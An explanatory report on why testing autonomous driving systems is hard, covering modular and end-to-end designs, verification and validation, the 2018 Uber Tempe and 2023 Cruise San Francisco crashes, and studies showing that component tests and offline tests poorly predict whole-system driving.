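# Why testing complex AI systems is hard: separately tested parts, open-source code and the driving scenarios of autonomous vehicles

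## How a self-driving system is built and how it is tested

In a self-driving car, sensors, computers and software do the driving. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, limits the term to systems that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. A system only has to do this within its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. A robotaxi that works only on the city streets of Phoenix therefore counts, even if it couldn't drive on a snowy mountain pass.

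The same document sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For testing, the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters far more than the others. Up to Level 2, a human is the driver and must watch the road, however much of the steering and braking the software does. From Level 3, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. Level 3 still needs a person ready to take over on request, while Level 4 needs nobody within its domain, and Level 5 has no such limits on where it can drive. The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, so SAE International still counts a person who stops paying attention while using Level 1 cruise control as the driver.

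The levels are therefore a poor guide to how capable a car seems to a passenger. Mercedes-Benz is bringing a point-to-point driving system to the United States, starting in selected Californian cities in December 2026, but it is a driver-assistance product (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can also handle a whole trip, but the person behind the wheel remains responsible. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, runs Level 4 cars with nobody behind the wheel. A test of a supervised car tests the software and the human together, so its results do not apply to the software alone.

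### From the kerb to the brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 miles an hour. In the classic modular design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), the car responds through a chain of separate parts, each passing its output to the next.

A self-driving system first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record images, lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a 3D cloud of points, and radar measures distance and speed. Perception turns this data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian at a particular position moving left at walking pace. Localisation compares the sensor readings with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is, and so whether the pedestrian is in the car's lane or on the pavement beside it. Prediction uses the objects and the map to forecast where each object will be over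 the next several seconds. It might give a high probability that the pedestrian keeps walking and a low one that they step back. Planning uses those forecasts to choose a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control then converts the trajectory into commands for the brakes, throttle and steering.

A self-driving system has little time to react. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers 13.4 metres every second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, it needs 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 13 metres, to stop. If it must stop within 20 metres, that leaves 7 metres, or roughly half a second, between the first laser reflection and the moment the brakes engage. Each part of the system uses some of that time, so testing one part alone cannot show whether the total is short enough.

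Each part also depends on the output of the previous one. The planner receives only a box with a position and a velocity, not the camera image. If perception puts the box a metre too far to the right, the planner may produce a plan that is good for that position but wrong for the actual street.

Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that the modular design makes faults easier to trace and lets engineers improve or replace one part at a time. But it also encourages them to improve each part against its own measure. Perception modules may be optimised for detection scores that are "only weakly related to planning", according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of newer designs. For example, a detector scored on the share of objects it finds can score as much for finding a parked van across the road as for finding a pedestrian at the kerb, though only the pedestrian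 affects whether the car should brake.

### One network in place of many

End-to-end designs are a response to this problem. A single trained network takes in the sensor data and outputs a driving path, or even steering and acceleration commands. During training, the software compares the network's output with what a good driver did and passes the error back through every layer, so that each layer is adjusted to improve the driving instead of a detection score. Developers commonly start by training the network to imitate human drivers, then use rewards and simulated rare events to improve it further. Tesla switched to such a network in 2024 with version 12 of its software, which eliminated thousands of lines of hand-written code. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Wayve and Waabi are taking a similar approach.

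With an end-to-end network, testers lose the intermediate results. In a modular car, they can stop the chain after perception and check whether the pedestrian is on its list of detected objects. A pure end-to-end network need not contain such a list, so if the car fails to brake, the reason lies somewhere among a very large number of learned weights.

In practice the two designs overlap. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov argues that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Waymo trains its model end to end but keeps objects and road features as explicit outputs. Other software can then check these outputs while the car is driving, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo also runs a separate layer that compares every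 proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. Wayve's network is meant to be seamless, but the company's diagram of it includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could not find out what that sub-system does.

Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. It may well be right, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also favour Waymo because of its head start. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more optimistic about end-to-end driving and think early experience shows it handling the rare situations that hand-written rules could not.

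### Tests of parts, joints and wholes

Engineers test at several levels. A component-level test checks one part alone, with its own inputs and pass mark. For example, engineers might run the detector on 10,000 labelled images and count the pedestrians it misses. An integration test connects parts and checks the interfaces between them, including whether perception and prediction use the same clock and coordinates. A system-level test runs the assembled vehicle, or the full software stack, and checks how it drives, including whether it stops for a pedestrian.

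Not everyone who works on testing self-driving systems tests both the modules and the whole system. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test these systems or research how to test them. Eighty worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones. Of the 100, 39 concentrated on testing modules, while 21 tested both modules and whole systems. More than half of the sample came from research institutes, so these numbers are at best a rough guide to testing inside car companies.

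Engineers traditionally organise such tests using the V model, which underlies ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. They work down the left arm of the V, writing requirements for the whole vehicle, then a design for each subsystem, then the code. They then work up the right arm, testing the code, the subsystems and finally the vehicle. Each test checks the result against the document directly across from it on the V.

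The diagram includes two kinds of testing. Verification checks whether the product meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right for the road. Suppose the specification requires the detector to find 99% of pedestrians on marked crossings, and it finds 99.3%. The detector passes verification, but the requirement doesn't cover the pedestrian in the example, who stepped out between parked cars, nowhere near a crossing. Koopman (2017), in *TechAD Talk on Highly Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, urges developers to keep the two kinds of testing apart. This is good advice because a verification failure calls for a fix to the software, while a validation failure calls for a new requirement and a search for whatever else the old one missed.

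The best-known account of where the V model strains is by Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. They complain that software testing is too often "simply a bug hunt", in which engineers run the whole system, patch whatever fails and run it again. They identify five areas of difficulty:

- **The driver is out of the loop.** An ordinary car's safety analysis can count on a human to correct some faults. A driverless car has no such person, so the software must deal with faults too.
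- **The requirements are complex.** Nobody has managed to write down everything that a competent driver does.
- **Some algorithms are non-deterministic.** The same scene can produce different paths on different runs, so one pass does not guarantee the next, and engineers may struggle to reproduce a failure.
- **Some parts learn by induction.** They generalise from examples, and the examples may mislead them.
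- **The system must be fail-operational.** A car on a motorway cannot just switch itself off when a computer dies. It has to keep driving long enough to stop somewhere safe.

Koopman and Wagner also suggest three approaches. Developers can release cars first in narrow conditions and relax the limits in stages. They can inject faults, for instance by withholding or corrupting the planner's object list, to find unusual failures faster than ordinary driving would. They can also pair a complicated part that proposes actions with a simpler one that can stop them, so that conventional safety methods need to cover only the simpler one. Waymo's checking layer seems to derive from this last idea, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as "AI-based". The hard limits it enforces may be easy to test, but its learned parts bring back some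 of the problem that the pairing was meant to avoid.

### What learning does to the scheme

Of the five areas, learning undermines the V model most, because it removes the requirements document on the model's left-hand side. "You don't know how to write the requirements," Koopman says in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Engineers turned to learning because they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Instead, they collect labelled examples and use them in place of a specification.

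A neural network can learn something unintended from its training examples. Koopman imagines a team that trains a car to avoid pedestrians using people in orange safety shirts. The network may have learned to recognise either arms and legs or orange shirts, and testing it with more people in orange shirts cannot show which, because the car will pass either way. Google researchers had a similar problem with a network that could identify dumbbells only in pictures that also contained an arm. The obvious remedy is broader data. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from the automotive testing standards body ASAM, describes the ideal as data covering every scenario that might occur after release, which no one can collect.

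The usual tools for inspecting software also stop working. RoboticLab's *Open issues of validating AI components*, an engineering wiki page, lists three: coverage analysis, code review and version control. In ordinary code, coverage analysis shows which lines and branches the tests have missed. But a neural network typically runs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles pedestrians. Code review fails because there is no hand-written logic to read. As for version control, a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of ordinary code, but retraining a network to cope with hats may also change how it responds to bicycles, so the old test results may not hold for the retrained network.

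As a partial substitute, engineers can compare the training data with the operational design domain and look for gaps. They can also test general properties, such as whether the detector recognises an object whichever way it is turned. Or they can specify what must not happen, beginning with collisions, though RoboticLab acknowledges that it is hard to argue that such a list is complete. Looking inside the network is harder still. None of the end-to-end testers in the survey by Liao and colleagues reported white-box testing, which uses full access to a system's inner workings.

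### Where the tests happen

The cheapest way to test a new version of the software is to feed it recorded sensor data and see what it would have done. This works well for perception, because what is in an image does not depend on what the car does next, but it works poorly for planning. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded pedestrian still moves as before, and within about a second the images show the street from a position the car would no longer be in. Waymo compares testing on recordings to stepping into a video replay.

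Closed-loop simulation fixes this by letting the other road users react. It also lets engineers test situations too rare to wait for on a road. Waymo's simulator can produce a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, according to the company's announcement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026). But simulated pedestrians are only as realistic as the model that controls them, and simulated lidar has only the flaws that its developers or their training data introduced.

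Track testing uses a car's real brakes and sensors on real surfaces, such as wet tarmac. Testers also know what is on the track, as Paul Spence points out in slides for a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Because they placed the dummy pedestrian themselves, they can measure how far off the car's estimate of its position was. Track tests lack variety, however, because people have to set up every scene.

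Public roads offer variety but, in Spence's phrase, "few external knowns". Nobody keeps an independent record of where each pedestrian was, so if the car overlooks one and no harm results, the mistake may go unnoticed. Dangerous events are also rare, so proving safety through road testing is very slow. When a safety driver takes over, the test ends before anyone learns what the software would have done. Waymo argues that simulation and supervised driving both hide situations that appear only once the car drives on its own. This argument favors Waymo, which has 200 million driverless miles, but the point about the safety driver is still valid.

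Each test setting misses different problems, so regulators have begun to ask for tests in more than one. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require manufacturers to show their systems are sound through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. Combining these tests helps, but four difficulties remain.

Parts that pass their own tests can fail when engineers combine them, as happened before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Driving software uses open-source code, which brings in other code that the developers did not write and may not know about. Even a simple situation, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, has more variations in speed, distance, light and behaviour than any test programme can run. The total number of miles driven, however large, does not show which situations the car encountered.

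## Two crashes traced to how the parts worked together: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents in complex systems can happen without any part breaking, though investigators usually look for a broken part. In her lecture notes, *System Safety*, she separates component failure accidents from component interaction accidents. A burst brake line is a component failure. If two computers each send a correct command to the brakes and the commands conflict, the car may crash even though nothing has broken.

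Testing each component separately can catch the weak brake line but will miss the conflict between the two computers, because each computer passes its own test.

Investigators traced two self-driving car crashes, one in Arizona and one in California, to how the cars' parts worked together. They could follow the software's outputs to within a fraction of a second because both cars kept detailed logs.

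### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated driving system, installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was controlling the car, and one human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The woman was crossing more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and the car approached at about 45 miles an hour, the speed limit.

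The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency found that the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. A car at that speed needs roughly 28 metres to stop under firm braking, so it had plenty of room to stop.

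The problem arose between detecting her and predicting her path. Uber's software predicted an object's path from the goal typical of its class and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already seen it. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and started again from its current position.

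The woman's classification changed again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
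| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel up the road. It did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, although her successive positions showed that she was heading there.

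Discarding an object's history when its label changed made some sense, because a forecast made for a car is not much use once the software reclassifies the object as a bicycle. But the recorded positions remain valid whatever the label. The rule would seldom have mattered if the classifier had been steady, and the changes of label would have done far less harm if the software had kept the history.

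The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers, even though Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Even with the correct classification, the software might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict a crossing only from the speed of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

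### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber defined either as an emergency. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a feature known as action suppression. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It expected the software to use the time to check the hazard and look for a way round it, or the operator to take over. But the software did not alert the operator until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

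Even then, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the software planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the pause. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking could build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and it had 1.2. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, gives an impact at about 35 mph if the car had started braking at once within both limits, and about 17 mph if it had gone straight to the maximum. Removing the pause alone would therefore have changed fairly little. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and quadrupled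 the rate at which braking could build up.

The Volvo also had a factory-installed system, City Safety, that can detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake without the driver. It might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

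Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. With no response from the driver, automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

These results probably overstate the system's performance slightly. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant pace, and it had an interest in the result. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, almost exactly the car's speed at that point. But even imperfect braking could have reduced the impact speed below the actual 39 mph.

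That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. When police re-enacted the scene at night, an officer in the driver's seat could see a stand-in for the woman from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

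### What a test could have found in Tempe

The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The radar and lidar detected the woman. The history rule, the pause, the braking limits and the automatic shutdown of City Safety all worked as designed. Among the technical parts, only the classifier clearly performed badly, and even its mistakes need not have been fatal, because the software could have detected that the woman was crossing the road without classifying her correctly.

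A system-level test could have exposed this. Uber could have driven the complete car at 45 mph, at night, with nobody touching the controls, towards a soft dummy pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. It already had much of the equipment, because it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some simulating jaywalkers, but those exercises tested whether the operators would react.

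Uber could also have tested the old software in a simulation of a similar scene before the crash in March. After the crash, it recreated the scene and ran it with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal. The new software classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

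Road testing had not revealed the problem, although Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Attentive operators may have helped hide it by braking for jaywalkers before the software had to.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had no operator in its car to hide or correct a mistake. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) included both reports in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) merged the two accounts into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

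At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. About two seconds later she landed in front of the Cruise car.

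Cruise's software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route. It had no step to check whether two other road users might hit each other, so the car kept going.

The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. According to Exponent, that was also the last moment when a brake command could have prevented contact. The software sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Koopman stresses that the car could physically have stopped in time, while Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Both can be right, because the car would have had to react at the instant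 she landed. Koopman's stronger point is that there were earlier warning signs. She had stopped in live traffic, and another car had then hit her a few feet away. Some human drivers would have slowed down at that.

Koopman also criticises how the car behaved before anything had gone wrong. It sped up by 8 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule on approaching people in crosswalks. It may not have been an isolated case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians, citing two crash reports and two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

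### Why the car moved again

The Cruise car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. It stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, with her underneath.

Cruise's cars used dedicated software, the Collision Detection Subsystem, to handle collisions. It estimated where on the car an impact had occurred and how serious it was, then chose a response. After some collisions the car was supposed to stop and stay put, but after less serious ones it was supposed to pull over so that it would not block the road or cause another crash.

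The subsystem used the woman's last tracked position to locate the impact. She was lying low in front of the car, and the car's body blocked the lidar's view of all of her except one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, so the subsystem classified the impact as a side collision and instructed the car to pull over.

The second error was in the stored map, which labelled the edge of the outermost lane wrongly. The manoeuvre was supposed to take the car to that lane, and the car was already there, but because of the wrong label the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would have had no reason to move.

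A mechanism designed for a different problem finally stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip. The mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded mode, meant for malfunctions, in which it gradually slowed down. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Without the degraded mode, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel.

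Other information that could have helped went unused. A camera on the left side had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them after the impact. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. One later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved at all.

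Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The mislabelled lane edge was an error in the data. Because the tracking was poor, the collision subsystem wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car then did what Cruise had designed it to do after one. Koopman calls such shortcomings functional insufficiencies, meaning that the software runs as written but isn't good enough for the situation. The term is useful because a search for bugs would miss these shortcomings.

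### A test that continues after the impact

To find this problem, Cruise needed to have the complete car, or a simulation of its full software, hit a dummy lying low in its path, and then watch what the car did next. Many driving tests would count the collision as a failure and stop there, without testing the software that decides what to do after a collision.

Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such a sequence; Koopman quotes the phrase "insane hypothetical". Few people would have thought of a hit-and-run driver throwing someone in front of a robotaxi, but testers did not need to. They could have used fault injection, which Koopman and Wagner had recommended in 2016, to delete or shift an object's tracked position just before a simulated impact. The same method would have worked on Uber's car, by switching an object's label every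 half second.

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating comparable situations, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The company found that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. It recalled the software in all 950 driverless units and wrote an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. NHTSA dates the recall to 7 November 2023.

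Cruise also estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. At the estimated rate, 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions would be expected over that distance. Even a clean record would therefore have been almost no evidence that the software was free of this fault, though one well-chosen test might have found it.

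### Was it one part, or the company?

The recall suggests a simpler explanation, which is that one subsystem was defective and Cruise repaired it. Cruise's official recall form, the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, adds to that impression because it lists the Collision Detection Subsystem as the component and only "NR" as the cause.

This is partly right. A component-level test could have fed the subsystem the kind of bad track that a car produces when someone is under its bumper, and the subsystem would have failed. But to write that test, somebody had to know how other parts of the car, the lidar and the tracker, behave at close range. An accurate track would also have produced the right response, and an accurate map would have kept the car where it was. The update made the car safer at the point where these errors combined, but that doesn't mean the subsystem caused the accident by itself.

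A single faulty part is a weaker explanation for the Uber crash. Most of Uber's repairs changed how other parts used the classifier's output or how the car braked, even though the classifier is the obvious part to blame. The company also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. These changes resolved the incompatibility that had led engineers to switch off City Safety, so it could stay on.

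The case against the company is stronger, and for Uber it is close to what the NTSB concluded. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

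Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Prosecutors nevertheless said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI systems.

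A better safety culture could well have saved the woman's life. But if it had done so only by keeping the operator's eyes on the road, the software would have remained just as dangerous, and Uber was developing a car that would eventually have no operator.

The best-known evidence about Cruise's culture concerns what happened after the crash. Quinn Emanuel criticised "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise staff had tried to show officials a full video of the crash, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, without telling them that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff.

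All of this happened after the car moved, so it can't explain why the car moved. Cruise's culture may have contributed to the design, but neither firm's report establishes whether it did. Quinn Emanuel excluded Cruise's safety processes from its review, and Exponent excluded Cruise's safety systems and culture. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

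Leveson's accident model, STAMP, covers both the technical and the organisational explanation. Her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety* (2018), describes safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". On this view, software controls the brakes, an operator controls the software and managers control how operators work. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, even if nothing has broken.

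Leveson's method for finding such hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers list the commands each controller can give, then ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, withhold it or give it at the wrong time. In Tempe, the dangerous step was withholding the command to brake. In San Francisco, it was giving the command to pull over while someone was under the car. An engineer could have listed either hazard without predicting the particular crash.

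This view is so broad that almost any accident can count as an interaction once the system includes the managers. For testing, it is more useful to ask whether each part could have passed a reasonable test of its own while the whole car still failed. Most of the parts in Uber's car could have. Cruise's case is more mixed because the map was wrong and the tracking was poor at close range, but the car started moving again only because these faults combined.

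Two crashes cannot show how common this is, because investigators look closely only at the combinations that hurt someone. To measure how common it is, researchers have to run the same driving software through both kinds of test and compare the results.

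## Experiments that compare tests of parts with tests of the whole

Engineers can sometimes calculate a system's reliability from tests of its parts. Suppose a car depends on five parts in a chain (perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control), and each works in 99.9% of encounters with a pedestrian. If the failures are independent, all five work in 0.999⁵ of encounters, or about 99.5%.

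Whether parts fail independently matters much less for a chain than for backups. If each of the five parts in the chain fails in 0.1% of encounters, the chain fails in 0.5% of encounters when the failures never coincide and in 0.1% when they always do. If a camera and a lidar that back each other up each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If fog blinds them both, that could happen as often as once in 1,000.

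The calculation also assumes that each part receives the kind of inputs engineers tested it on, which is an easier assumption to violate. Suppose the planner works 99.9% of the time with a steady list of objects, but only 95% of the time when the labels keep changing, as they did before the Tempe crash. The success rate of the whole chain then drops to about 94.6% when labels keep changing, even though the parts are the same.

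Assume-guarantee reasoning is a stricter way to combine results. Engineers give each part a contract, which states what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The perception contract might guarantee that, in clear weather, the system reports the position of every pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most half a metre. The planning contract might assume reports of that quality and guarantee a path at least 1.5 metres from every reported position. If the car follows the path exactly, it must stay at least a metre from every pedestrian in that range. Engineers can check each contract separately, as long as the guarantees of some parts cover the assumptions of the others.

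Learned parts rarely come with guarantees this strong. If a detector finds 99.3% of the pedestrians in a set of test images, the planner can't use this average to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss. The assumption is just as hard to write down. It might be that new images must resemble the training images, but there is no agreed way to check this. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, argue that learned models rarely behave like ordinary software modules because they "lack an explicit specification of their functionality".

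Driving also makes the contracts circular, because the images a camera records depend on where the car goes, which depends on how the software interpreted the previous images.

### The same networks on recordings and at the wheel

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how much this loop matters. They used three neural networks built for a public challenge run by the online school Udacity. Each network turns images from a front camera into a steering angle. In offline testing, they gave each network a fixed sequence of images and compared its steering angles with the correct ones. In online testing, they let each network steer a simulated car and measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

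To compare the two, they needed matching pass marks. A network passed online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. It passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, because a car travelling at 30 km/h and pointing 2.5 degrees off course drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. Each network went through the same 90 scenarios, with varied roads, weather and traffic:

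| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two kinds of test disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda, and when they disagreed, the network nearly always did better offline. In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The network's mistakes don't change recorded images, but when the network is steering, each small error moves the car and the next one adds to it.

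All three networks drove poorly, together failing 83% of the online tests. They still failed 77% of the ones they had passed offline, so an offline pass was only weak evidence that a network would pass online. An offline failure was much more informative, since the networks also failed online in 74 of the 76 tests they had failed offline.

The pass marks probably exaggerate the disagreement. At 60 km/h, the same steering error would carry the car twice as far off course, so the offline mark was lenient for faster scenarios. But the rank correlation between the two scores, which doesn't depend on pass marks, was also weak, below 0.5 for every network. Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions in which offline tests could replace online ones, but found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

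### A better part and a worse system

If a part's score is such a poor guide to the whole system's performance, improving the part might even make the system worse. Wu and colleagues call this a self-defeating improvement, but they count a case only if the system is still worse after engineers have retrained the later parts to work with the new one.

They found examples in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. A first model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, so the software can use disparity to build a 3D cloud of points, which it passes to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the first model with one trained to reduce errors in disparity instead of errors in distance. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, so the new model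 was better when tested separately.

The detectors mostly got worse. With one detector design, the score for cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, and the score for pedestrians fell from 34.42 to 27.64. With a second design, the score for cars fell by about a point and the score for pedestrians stayed level.

The likely causes were different for cars and pedestrians. The new model was more accurate nearby but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were, and the average error did not show this difference. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But the detector had been trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. The new model raised the first design's score, from 30.53 to 34.20, only after the researchers limited the detector's training data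 to people within 20 metres.

These scores measure detection, and a one-point drop might make no difference to how a car drives. But the experiment shows that an ordinary approval process, which accepts a new version of a part if it beats the old one on that part's own test, would have accepted a change that made the detectors worse.

Changes that are harmless individually can also do harm together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that keeps revising itself. In one round, it adopted seven changes, each safe individually. Afterwards, the detector recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not repair it.

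### How often one part is to blame

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figures for a full driving system. The researchers tested Pylot, a research system with separate modules, in the open-source simulator CARLA. They first ran two existing tools that search for scenarios in which the car crashes. The tools produced 363 collisions, and the researchers could trace only about a third of them to a single module. In most of the others, several modules had made errors before the crash.

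This is some evidence that combined failures are common, but the exact share means little because it differed between the two tools (48% and 72%) and depends on how large an error must be to count.

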